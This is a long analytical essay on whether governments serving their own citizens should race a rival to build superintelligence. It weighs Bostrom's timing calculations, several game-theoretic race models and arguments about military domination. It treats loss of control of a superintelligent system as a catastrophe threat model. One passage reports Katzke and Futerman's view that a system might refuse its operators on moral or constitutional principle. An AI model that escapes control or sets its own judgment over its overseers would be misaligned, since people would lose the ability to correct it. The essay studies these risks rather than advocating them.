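A duty to compatriots doesn't settle this disagreement, although some accounts of the duty help. If a government is responsible for a population as Robert Goodin's lifeguard is responsible for swimmers, it has to protect whoever is there, but this doesn't imply anything about whether there should be more of them. On Miller's account, a nation has a history and can have a future, so its members might regard its end as a loss beyond their own deaths. A nation can sometimes survive foreign rule, as Poland did, but not the death of all its people.

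Supporters of racing who justify a risk of extinction by appealing to future generations living under tyranny therefore need to explain why it would matter so much less if those generations never lived.

### May a government gamble with lives to protect liberty?

Countries have often gone to war to stay free, knowing that many citizens would die. This seems to show that liberty can be worth a great many lives. But in most such wars, some people survive and live in freedom. If racing ended in extinction, nobody would be left to enjoy the liberty the government had tried to protect. Past wars therefore support accepting some risk for the sake of liberty, but they don't show how large a risk of extinction would be acceptable.

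Kavka proposes that when the difference between outcomes is comparable to the life or death of a very large number of people, choosing the policy with the best overall consequences should override other moral considerations. To make this principle easier to accept, he limits it to preventing great harms, in cases where people would probably suffer serious injustice otherwise and there is at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing innocent people.

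Racing to avoid subjection could satisfy these conditions, since conquest would be a disaster and an injustice, and a government that races does not intend to kill anyone. But the principle favours racing only if racing has the best consequences. Kavka's calculation counts everyone's welfare, though a government could apply the same test to its citizens alone. Even when the aim is liberty, the principle supports racing only if it is a good gamble for citizens.

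Kavka's cautious version gives less support to racing for prosperity. He considers it highly questionable to do one person a serious injustice to benefit others, but accepts it more readily to prevent a disaster that is itself gravely unjust. Risking citizens' lives to make others richer is harder to justify than risking them to keep all citizens free.

Racing also differs from nuclear deterrence. A successful threat of retaliation is never carried out, so it need not harm anyone. Kavka gives the example of a small country that may prevent an invasion by being ready to resist even if resistance would be suicidal. Its people might be wise to declare that they would rather die than surrender, because the declaration could save them from having to do either. Racing, however, endangers citizens even if the rival is intimidated and drops out, since the winner might still lose control of the system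 it builds.

### The case for getting there sooner

The strongest argument that speed is in citizens' own interests concerns ageing and disease, and it would apply even without a foreign rival. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also helped devise the model of competing teams, compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He points out that 170,000 people already die every day. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today.

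His simplest calculation assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. With ageing cured, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If building superintelligence immediately has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it increases average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would accept a risk of up to one-third.

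These figures compare building superintelligence now with never building it. Governments and companies can also wait while researchers make it safer, so Bostrom calculates when waiting stops being worthwhile. Suppose researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under his formula, the best wait is about eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50 per cent. In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, because after that, in his model, waiting longer is expected to lose more lives than launching.

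Bostrom finds that people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer if superintelligence would lengthen their lives without improving them. If they discount each later year by 3 per cent, the eight-month wait becomes more than two and a half years. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss to either double their remaining years or die at once. Allowing for this caution lengthens the recommended waits further, though he finds they are usually still modest.

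The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. To give people an average of 40 more years, it assumes that 2.5 per cent die every year from the start. But the actual figure, 170,000 deaths a day, amounts to only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people die when they are old. Suppose 1 per cent of those now alive die each year, and the risk again starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth annually. If developers launch at once, 80 per cent of people get the long life. If they wait nine years, about 91 per cent live to see the launch and the risk falls to about 8 per cent, so about 84 per cent get it. At the model's higher death rate, only 74 per cent would get it after the same wait.

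People also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. A reader who discussed Bostrom's paper online objected that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom considers concern for relatives and suggests that it roughly balances out, since the old may want a delay for their grandchildren while the young may want more speed for their parents. Nothing so obviously offsets the wish that the world should continue. In a preface, Bostrom acknowledges that an overall verdict on timing would have to include important factors he leaves out.

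Another critic, the mathematician Olle Häggström, describes Bostrom's paper in *Full speed ahead* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström writes that he is 58 and worries that AI might kill him before he reaches 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people generally have more reason to want superintelligence soon, since they have fewer years to lose and less time to wait. But a 58-year-old may still reasonably prefer to wait if he thinks the danger is great and could soon be much smaller.

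### Which citizens gain from speed

Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young, healthy and comfortable. A government has to decide whether the interests of the worst off should count for more, so it can't consider only those of the average citizen. Bostrom thinks giving the worst off priority would usually favour a somewhat earlier launch. Leaders tend to be older than the people they govern and may want the glory of success, so their personal interests could favour more speed than most citizens would want.

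By the same reasoning, if everyone faces the same risk and would enjoy the same cures, an American government that counts only Americans should want to wait longer than an impartial one. People in rich countries have more to lose than people in poor ones, and Bostrom notes that they also have more years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations.

Even if an early launch would benefit citizens, racing might not. Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. A country in a close race might have no time for that pause, which is what makes hurrying worthwhile.

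The benefit of racing is also limited to the time it saves. At the worldwide death rate implied by Bostrom's figure, about 2.6 million of 340 million citizens would die in a year. If racing brought a complete set of cures one year earlier, it could save at most about that many. One extra percentage point of extinction risk would add 3.4 million expected deaths among the same citizens. To save as many people now alive as it would be expected to kill, racing would have to bring the cures forward by about sixteen months for every percentage point of risk it added. That figure would be higher if the cures took years to test and distribute after the launch.

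Much of that time saving could disappear if another country would build the system anyway. Knowledge of how to treat a disease can cross borders, and companies that make a medicine usually want to sell it abroad. Bostrom leaves aside any extra benefits for citizens of the leading country, so his argument is about when superintelligence should arrive, whoever builds it. A hostile rival might withhold its cures or demand a high price for them, so citizens have some reason to want their own country to have the system. But if a rival would sell the cures two years later, a government should count only those two years of earlier access as the benefit of racing, not the whole value of curing disease.

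## When restraint serves citizens better, alone and by agreement

After deciding how much winning, subjection to a rival and catastrophe matter to its citizens, a government still has to consider what the rival will do. It should stop racing on its own only if restraint is best for its citizens even when the rival keeps racing. Otherwise, it may need an agreement with the rival.

Game models of the AI race help tell these situations apart. The invented tables above gave racing a fixed benefit, but in the models the benefit comes from a better chance of finishing first. The models' payoffs can represent the welfare of one nation's citizens alone.

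### One hasty country endangers both

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two equal countries that each choose once how fast to develop AGI, without knowing the other's choice. Each can keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first. Its citizens receive a benefit *A*, and the other country's citizens receive a benefit *B*, which is also positive because the technology spreads.

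If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both populations suffer harm *c* from misuse, loss of control and conflict. The table gives the payoff to one country's citizens when *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2.

| What the countries do | Formula | *c* = 1 | *c* = 4 |
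|---|---|---|---|
| **Both are careful** | (*A* + *B*)/2 | 6 | 6 |
| **Own country accelerates alone** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| **Own country is careful alone** | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| **Both accelerate** | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* | 5 | 2 |

Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. Winning instead of losing is worth 8 to its citizens, so the 30-point increase is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, or in general (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If the harm from accelerating is 1, the gain exceeds it and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is 4, a government loses by breaking an agreement and the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

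Against a rival that accelerates, being careful leaves a country's citizens 2.4 worse off in both columns. This would be true even if *c* were 1,000, because one hasty country is enough to impose all of *c* on the careful country's citizens. In this model, stopping alone never benefits a country's citizens as long as first place is better than second. Abraham and colleagues mention that second place might be better, for example because a latecomer can learn from the winner's efforts. In that case, a country would have no reason to hurry, whatever its rival did.

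As in the earlier stag hunt, a government needs less confidence in its rival when the potential loss is larger. Suppose it thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q*. Accelerating gains its citizens 2.4 whatever the rival does, but loses them *c* only if the rival would have been careful, because otherwise they lose *c* anyway. Restraint is therefore better when *q* is greater than 2.4/*c*. The government must be more than 60 per cent confident if *c* is 4, but only more than 20 per cent confident if *c* is 12.

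Fear of subjection makes an agreement harder to sustain. If losing were worth −10 to citizens instead of 2, accelerating would gain them 0.3 × 20 = 6, and a loss of 4 would no longer be enough to deter them from it.

### Agreeing not to build

In that model, a careful country may still finish first, so the countries still compete even under an agreement. Two governments could instead agree not to build superintelligence at all. In a simple model of this choice, the status quo has a value of 0. If a country builds first and keeps control, its citizens gain *W* and the other country's citizens lose *L*. With probability *p*, the first system escapes control and both populations lose *D*. If both countries build, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first system matters.

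Suppose both governments are holding back and one considers breaking the agreement. It would be the only builder, so its citizens would gain *W* with probability 1 − *p* and lose *D* with probability *p*. This is worse than 0 when

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 per cent. If catastrophe is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

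The formula doesn't contain *L*, so the threshold is the same however terrible subjection would be. If its rival keeps the agreement, a country can't lose the race whether it keeps the agreement or breaks it, because the rival isn't racing. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, a careful country facing a careful rival has an even chance of losing, so it is tempted to speed up for fear of losing.

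The next table uses a *W* and an *L* of 10 and a *D* of 90, which puts the threshold at 10 per cent.

| What the countries do | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 0 | 0 |
| **Own country builds alone** | 5 | −10 |
| **Own country holds back alone** | −14 | −26 |
| **Both build** | −4.5 | −18 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a stag hunt. In both, holding back against a rival that builds is the worst outcome. The first system is equally dangerous whoever builds it, so a government that holds back alone doesn't make its citizens safer. If the system works, holding back only turns an even chance of winning into a certain loss. Against a rival that builds, building and holding back are equally good only if catastrophe is certain.

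How bad subjection would be still matters to a government that is unsure whether its rival will hold back. With a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and an *L* of 10, restraint is better if the rival is at least 44 per cent likely to hold back. That threshold rises to 67 per cent if *L* is 40, and to 80 per cent if subjection is as bad as catastrophe. A government that dreads subjection may therefore race because it fears its rival will cheat, even if it has no wish to cheat itself.

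Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and argue that checks on an agreement needn't be perfect. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two figures, which doesn't fit the game they describe.) With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it is more than 11 per cent confident that its rival will too.

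They also describe a government that would build superintelligence despite a serious danger to humanity. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build it. If they don't, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and that this will end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that considers those outcomes equally bad will build, because that carries the smaller risk. An agreement that cut the chance of China building to below 10 per cent would reverse the choice. Even without an agreement, holding back would be better if the whole 20 per cent were a chance of subjection to China, and subjection were less than half as bad for citizens as catastrophe.

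The 10 per cent threshold compares building superintelligence with never building it. Because it covers all of the technology's danger, and not only the part added by haste, it supports a ban more directly than it supports going slowly. In the calculation, a ban is also worth no more than life today. If researchers used the time to make the technology safe, and citizens could expect to gain half of *W* later, the threshold for stable restraint would fall to 5 per cent. On Nick Bostrom's simplest assumptions, however, the formula gives a threshold of 97 per cent, the same as his own comparison of building superintelligence now with never building it.

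### When a careful winner is safe

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of both models. Each government either pauses, putting safety first, or races at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A country that pauses can still finish first with a safe system, so a "pause" here is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. Only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, so a government that pauses alone removes the danger when it still wins.

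On the scale used by Roussel and colleagues, a safe win is worth 1, catastrophe is worth −*k*, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. Two equally capable countries each have an even chance of winning if both race or both pause. With technological uncertainty set at 0.1, racing against a pausing rival raises a country's chance of winning to 82 per cent.

If its rival pauses, a country that also pauses wins safely half the time, which is worth 0.5. If it races, it has an 82 per cent chance of finishing first, and 15 per cent of those wins end in catastrophe. Racing is therefore worth about 0.695 − 0.123*k*. Pausing is better once *k* reaches 1.59.

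If a country pauses while its rival races, it has an 18 per cent chance of a safe win. The other 82 per cent of the time the rival wins, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, so pausing is worth about 0.182 − 0.123*k*. If both race, the country has an even chance of winning and the risk is 15 per cent whoever wins, so racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*k*. Pausing alone cuts the chance of catastrophe by less than three percentage points, from 15 to about 12.3 per cent, but it also cuts the chance of a safe win from 42.5 to 18.2 per cent. Pausing alone is worthwhile only if *k* is at least 8.86.

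The same reasoning works for unequal countries. Let *P* be a country's chance of winning when both make the same choice, *r* the risk from racing, and *m* the factor by which racing multiplies the country's odds of beating a rival that pauses. For winner-takes-all stakes, pausing is better against a restrained rival if

*k* ≥ (1 − *P*)(1 − 1/*m*)/*r* − 1,

and against a racing rival if

*k* ≥ (1 − *P*)(1 − *r*)(*m* − 1)/*r* − 1.

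Roussel and colleagues set *m* at 2.718 to the power *r*/σ, where *r* is the risk and σ is technological uncertainty. When *r* is 0.15 and σ is 0.1, *m* is 4.48, which raises a 50 per cent chance to the 82 per cent above.

Zero on this scale is subjection, not life today, so *k* is the gap between subjection and catastrophe divided by the gap between winning and subjection. The values used above for a ban were +10 for winning, −10 for subjection and −90 for catastrophe. Catastrophe is then 80 below subjection and winning is 20 above it, so *k* is 4. An agreement would hold, but stopping alone would not be worthwhile. If subjection were −40, *k* would be only 1, and even an agreement would fail. For *k* to reach 8.86 with the other two values unchanged, subjection would have to be almost as good as life today, which few people who worry about a rival's victory would accept.

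### Leaders and laggards

When one country is ahead, the thresholds differ, because the country behind has more to gain by cutting corners. The table gives the smallest *k* at which each country would pause, for three sizes of lead.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | 50% | 73% | 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses if the laggard does** | 1.59 | 0.39 | always |
| **Leader pauses even if the laggard races** | 8.86 | 4.31 | 1.35 |
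| **Laggard pauses if the leader does** | 1.59 | 2.79 | 3.56 |
| **Laggard pauses even if the leader races** | 8.86 | 13.4 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible results into four cases. These include "Preemption", where the only stable outcome is that both countries race, which happens at parity if *k* is below 1.59. In "Trust", mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, which happens at parity if *k* is between 1.59 and 8.86. In "Safe Harmony", mutual restraint is the only stable outcome. At parity this requires a *k* above 8.86, but a lower *k* is enough when one country has a lead. If the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning, it will pause whatever the laggard does once *k* passes 4.31. The laggard will then pause too, because it will follow a leader that has paused once *k* passes 2.79.

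The last case, "Subversion", arises when the leader is far ahead. With an 88 per cent chance of winning and a *k* of 2, the leader's citizens are better off if it pauses, whatever the laggard does. But the laggard can raise its own chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, and at that *k* it will. Pausing is still best for the leader's citizens, but it leaves them exposed to the risks of the laggard's racing.

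A government confident of its lead therefore has the weakest reason to race. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has insisted the United States is "leading China, and all others". If he is right, then under the model American citizens have more to gain from unilateral restraint than Chinese citizens do.

These thresholds move a good deal when the assumptions change. Each row below changes one assumption for two equal countries.

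| Assumption | Pause if the rival does | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **As above** | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| **A safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0** | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| **Technological uncertainty is 0.2** | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| **Racing carries a 5% risk** | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| **Racing carries a 30% risk** | 0.58 | 21.3 |
| **A careful winner still has a 5% risk** | 2.69 | 13.8 |

The second row matters because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring complete domination. If they are right, restraint becomes easier in both columns. More technological uncertainty also makes restraint easier, because racing against a restrained rival then raises a country's chance of winning only to 68 per cent. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two countries always wins in their formulas, so the uncertainty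 is more like luck in who wins.

In the rows for different levels of risk, a more dangerous race makes an agreement easier to keep but stopping alone harder. This is because the model links danger to speed, so a country that accepts twice the risk also gets a bigger head start, and a rival that pauses falls further behind. If racing became more dangerous without becoming faster, stopping alone would get easier too.

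The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite data from over 2,700 researchers, 38 to 51 per cent of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on this scale. These surveys, too, measure the total danger, but the model attributes the whole 15 per cent to racing. Relaxing that assumption, as in the last row of the table, raises both thresholds by more than half.

### The same stakes in all three models

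The models are easier to compare if citizens value each outcome the same way in all of them. Here, winning is worth +10, subjection −10 and catastrophe −90. A race has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a lone racer has an 82 per cent chance of winning. In Abraham and colleagues' model, *c* can be 15 per cent of 90, or 13.5.

In all three models, mutual restraint is then stable and a country doesn't gain by stopping alone. The confidence a government needs in its rival is 47 per cent in Abraham and colleagues' model, 63 per cent in the model of a ban and 31 per cent in Roussel and colleagues' model. A ban requires the most confidence because a country that keeps to it alone is certain to lose the race. In the other two models a careful country may still finish first, and in Roussel and colleagues' model its victory is also safe.

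The models' agreement about stopping alone depends on a shared assumption, built into each model differently, that a second racer adds little or no danger. In Abraham and colleagues' model, one racer is enough to cause the full harm, and they note that their results would change if two caused more. The other two models count only the winner's system. But a country that loses the race might finish its own system a little later, and people could lose control of that one too. Roussel and colleagues list this possibility as a limit of their model but do not analyze it.

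Suppose each racer's system has an independent chance of causing a catastrophe, whether or not it comes first. In the model of a ban, two racers with a 20 per cent risk each would create a 36 per cent risk together. A mutual race would then be worth −32.4, while holding back alone would still be worth −26. With *W* and *L* equal, holding back alone is better than racing once *p* is greater than *L*/*D*, which is about 11 per cent here. The threshold now depends on the fear of subjection, since a larger *L* raises it.

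The effect is larger still in Roussel and colleagues' model. If both race, the chance of catastrophe rises from 15 to about 28 per cent. The *k* needed to pause falls from 8.86 to 1.62 against a racing rival, and from 1.59 to 1.30 against a restrained one. In Abraham and colleagues' model, if each racer adds its own cost of *c*, stopping alone is the better choice whenever *c* is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). With the original numbers and a cost of 4 per racer, citizens get −2 if both countries accelerate and −0.4 if only their own is careful. With the shared stakes of +10, −10 and −90, stopping alone is now the better choice in all three models.

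The case for unilateral restraint depends heavily on whether the losing project remains dangerous. It might not, because the winner could use a superintelligence to shut it down, or because both systems might fail for the same reasons. Supporters of racing usually assume that the winner gains a decisive advantage, in which case the loser's project ends when the race does. If the winner's advantage is smaller, the case for stopping alone is stronger, because the loser may well keep building and its citizens have less to fear from having lost.

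### When governments see different dangers

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two governments estimate the benefits and risks alike. Suppose that in their example one government estimates the harm from haste at 4 and the other at 1. The second will accelerate whatever its rival does. The first, if it realises this, will accelerate too, because being careful alone would leave its citizens 2.4 worse off and give them no protection. So even if 4 is the correct estimate, the first government still has to race, and by that estimate its citizens end up with 2 when they could have had 6.

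A shared estimate isn't enough if the governments don't know that they share it. Both might put the cost at 4 while each believes the other puts it at 1, and both would then race. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on. If an official in Washington becomes convinced that superintelligence is dangerous, that changes little until officials in Beijing have reason to believe that the official is convinced.

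The dangers themselves can also differ between countries. Abraham and colleagues mention that one country might be better at shifting the risk onto others. If haste really did harm one country's citizens by 1 and the other's by 4, better information wouldn't help. The less exposed country would want to race, and a rival that wanted an agreement would have to offer it something more.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious harm, which would move the world towards a stable moratorium. They point to a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, and to the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to link their AI safety institutes. In a later poll by the organisation behind the open letter, 64 per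 cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

This is decent evidence that worry is rising, but the thresholds depend on how catastrophe compares with subjection, and worry about China can rise at the same time. In 2025, after nearly all the events on that list, the White House published its plan for winning the race. Concern could also fade. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in controlling AGI might make governments complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have made them complacent about deterrence.

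### Playing more than once

Governments revise their AI policies every year, so a country that breaks an agreement can expect a response. This makes the race a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the threat of a future race can keep both sides careful now, provided nobody knows which round will be the last. If both sides knew exactly how many rounds remained, neither would have a reason to cooperate in the last one. Neither would then have anything to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

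Abraham and colleagues adapt this to a race that ends when somebody develops AGI. In each round, AGI arrives with probability *h*. If it doesn't, both countries earn something from their progress so far. Suppose both promise to stay careful until one of them accelerates, and then to accelerate for good. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

In the first example, *c* is 1 and a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. If interim earnings are the same at either pace, a country that cheats gains 2.4 only if AGI arrives in that round, before the rival responds, so its expected gain is 2.4*h*. But once both countries start to race, they continue until AGI arrives, so the cheating country's citizens are sure to lose 1. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if *h* is more than about 42 per cent. If a rival needs a year to notice and respond, and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving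 in that year, cheating brings an expected gain of 0.24 and a certain loss of 1.

The temptation to cheat grows as AGI gets closer. If the chance that it arrives before the rival can respond rises to 50 per cent, a country gains 1.2 by cheating and the agreement breaks down. A country may also cheat when AGI is far away if racing brings better products and higher profits in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues find cooperation easiest to sustain when careful development pays well along the way and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

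Enforcing an agreement with a grim trigger is also dangerous. If one government wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, both race forever, and both populations get 5 instead of 6. A government that puts its citizens first would want to forgive an apparent breach and return to restraint. But if its rival expects forgiveness, the threat deters less. Better monitoring helps with both problems, since it makes false alarms rarer and shortens the time in which a government can gain from cheating.

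Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies that can change speed at any moment gives separate thresholds for restraint by agreement and restraint alone. Suppose that racing at full speed raises a company's profits by 20 per cent a year, that a rival doing the same lowers them by 10 per cent, and that safety knowledge advances half as fast as a racing company does. Each company's profits then grow by 10 per cent a year if both race and by 5 per cent if both keep pace with safety knowledge, so mutual restraint lowers each company's profit growth by 5 percentage points. If the risk of disaster from going beyond the safe level is constant and below 5 per cent a year, neither company will stay restrained.

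A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 10 per cent a year, because its own growth halves and the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. It gains by slowing alone, at least for a while, only if the risk is above 10 per cent a year. When the risk is between 5 and 10 per cent, mutual restraint and a mutual race can both last. In one example in this range, a leader facing a rival that never slows down earns about 1.5 per cent less if it slows until the rival catches up than if it keeps racing.

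Only the leader can reduce the danger by slowing alone, because the danger depends on the most advanced system. Unexpectedly, stronger rivalry can make mutual restraint easier. If a rival's progress lowered profits by 15 per cent a year instead of 10, the companies would gain less from racing together, and mutual restraint would become possible at a risk of 2.5 per cent a year. The leader would still slow down alone only at a risk of 10 per cent.

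The two thresholds also determine when secrecy matters. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is below the lower threshold, companies won't restrain themselves however quickly they learn of each other's advances. When it is above the higher one, they can sustain restraint however long they take to learn of them. In between, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough, provided that the risk never rises above the higher threshold. Inspections would therefore be most useful when the danger is serious but not overwhelming.

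Repetition can mislead as well as help, because a race may look worthwhile at every step and still be a mistake overall. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, two players got 2 each in a round if both chose Unsafe and 1 each if both chose Safe. Over a whole race, they could expect 59 each if they always chose Safe and, before counting the setback that might follow, 68 each if they always chose Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the expected total for Unsafe falls to about 61, which is still more than for Safe. At 60 per cent it falls to 27. Officials who judge each year's progress separately could similarly miss a danger that builds up. In Root's models, repeated play on its own makes the competition between the United States and China worse.

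### From payoffs to policy

Nobody has measured the quantities that determine the outcomes of these games. A threshold of 10 per cent is useful to a government that believes the chance of catastrophe is either 1 per cent or 40 per cent, but not to one whose estimates range from 1 to 40 per cent. The value of a win is no easier to estimate, and it appears in every formula. A government can use the models to see which disagreements matter to its choice. In the model of a ban, for instance, officials who disagree about how bad Chinese rule would be can still agree that neither side would gain by breaking the ban.

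Real governments also have more than two options. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third, in which a country keeps developing AI but shifts its effort towards safety, and they expect it to be best only in a narrow range of conditions. They also expect restraint to be harder with more competitors. A treaty between the United States and China would protect citizens less if a third country could build the same system.

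The models treat each nation as one decision-maker with one set of payoffs. But as Roussel and colleagues point out, a president facing an election has personal stakes, so the *A* in his calculation may differ from his citizens' *A*.

Even with perfect information and faithful governments, the payoffs of a stag hunt don't determine whether both countries race or both hold back. Two governments that are already racing can each want restraint, know the other wants it too, and keep racing because neither can be sure the other will slow down at the same time.

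## The reply that a rival's lead would be worse for the same citizens

Supporters of racing can grant that a race is dangerous and still argue that stopping would be worse for a country's own citizens, because the rival would take the lead. The rival might then rule over them, or build a superintelligent system so carelessly that it killed them. Their own government, having fallen behind, would have no time to spare for safety and little influence over what the rival did. A government that puts its citizens first has to take these fears seriously, because they all concern harm to those citizens.

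### Domination by a rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the fullest account of the danger of a rival's lead in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences. The coalition had no more troops or tanks than Iraq, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.

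Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the gap he describes between the two sides in the Gulf War. He thinks new sensors could find an enemy's submarines, swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile it had. The losing country could not even threaten nuclear retaliation. If its new rulers also had robot police that never disobeyed, its citizens might never get free.

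Many American executives express similar fears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which described Chinese dominance as the "single greatest risk of AI". Anthropic, which Dario Amodei heads, counts the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI "among the greatest threats to a successful transition" in *2028* (2026). Its Claude Mythos Preview model can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. In an example more modest than conquest, Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

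### Whether a decisive advantage could last

Being first might not be enough to dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Supporters of racing seem to assume that at some level, AI lets its owner dominate everyone at lower levels, including a country one step behind. A country at level 30, though, might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would then need a large lead, which would be hard to gain and even harder to keep.

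Spies could close a lead quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where the top level would withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. A rival that stole a finished model could catch up almost at once if it had the skill to run and improve the model. Rivals can also use distillation, training their own model on the answers of a better one. Katzke and Futerman expect that if a leader pulled away gradually, other states would see the lead coming and interfere, and the new methods would spread across borders in the meantime.

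Turning intelligence into military power also takes time. The coalition's advantage in 1991 came from weapons it had already built and people it had already trained. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite historical work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think AI is unlikely to bring rapid military dominance. On this view, strength depends mostly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast a country could make them. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks a government could put new AI abilities to military use in weeks. That is plausible for hacking, which needs no factories. Disarming a nuclear power would be far slower, and James Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could do it.

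Aschenbrenner agrees that American laboratories are easy to steal from, and concludes that China will be a formidable competitor. But the same weakness means that a faster American programme also speeds up the Chinese one. China might guard its own secrets better, in which case theft would help China more than America. Americans would then have good reason to improve security at their laboratories, which they can do without racing.

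The strongest response to these doubts is that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a huge one before anyone could copy it. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months might then be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and that no state has a decisive advantage if it cannot control its own system. They are right, but this offers American citizens little comfort, because subjection to China becomes less likely only as a catastrophe that would also harm them becomes more likely.

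Permanent domination is therefore possible but far from certain, while lesser harms such as cyberattacks are much more likely. A government can protect its citizens from these lesser harms by keeping its defences up to date, even if it isn't the first to build superintelligence. If only a wide lead is decisive, a country close behind the leader is also safe from conquest. Staying close to a rival racing at full speed might still require moving fast, but it would allow more caution than trying to win.

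### The danger from a victorious government

Citizens who fear domination also have to consider what their own government would do with a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by the United States would be better than one led by China or Russia if the United States remained a liberal democracy. They doubt that it would remain one, because the first superintelligent system would be controlled by very few people, perhaps a company's leaders, the head of a government project or part of the national security establishment.

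A system that always obeyed its operators would never refuse to help them seize power. Katzke and Futerman think a system could refuse only if it put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a good soldier does when given an illegal order. Working out those principles and building them in would require political philosophers and public oversight as well as engineers. A hurried, secret project would leave little room for the philosophers or the oversight. Katzke and Futerman aren't sure that anyone could design a system compatible with democracy, even with more time.

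A government can include this danger in its estimate of what racing achieves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, and that lasting tyranny would follow 80 per cent of the rival's victories and 20 per cent of the country's own. The overall chance of tyranny is then 50 per cent without racing and 32 per cent with it, so racing protects citizens' liberty. But if the haste and secrecy of the race raise the danger from the country's own victory to 30 per cent, the chance of tyranny with racing is 40 per cent. If they raise it to 42.5 per cent, the chance is 50 per cent, the same as without racing.

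Supporters of racing can reasonably say that America's courts, elections and free press make tyranny at home less likely than tyranny under a foreign conqueror. Competition between American AI companies also reduces the risk at home, because no single group controls all the best systems. The national project that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended might end that competition and give fewer people control of the most powerful system.

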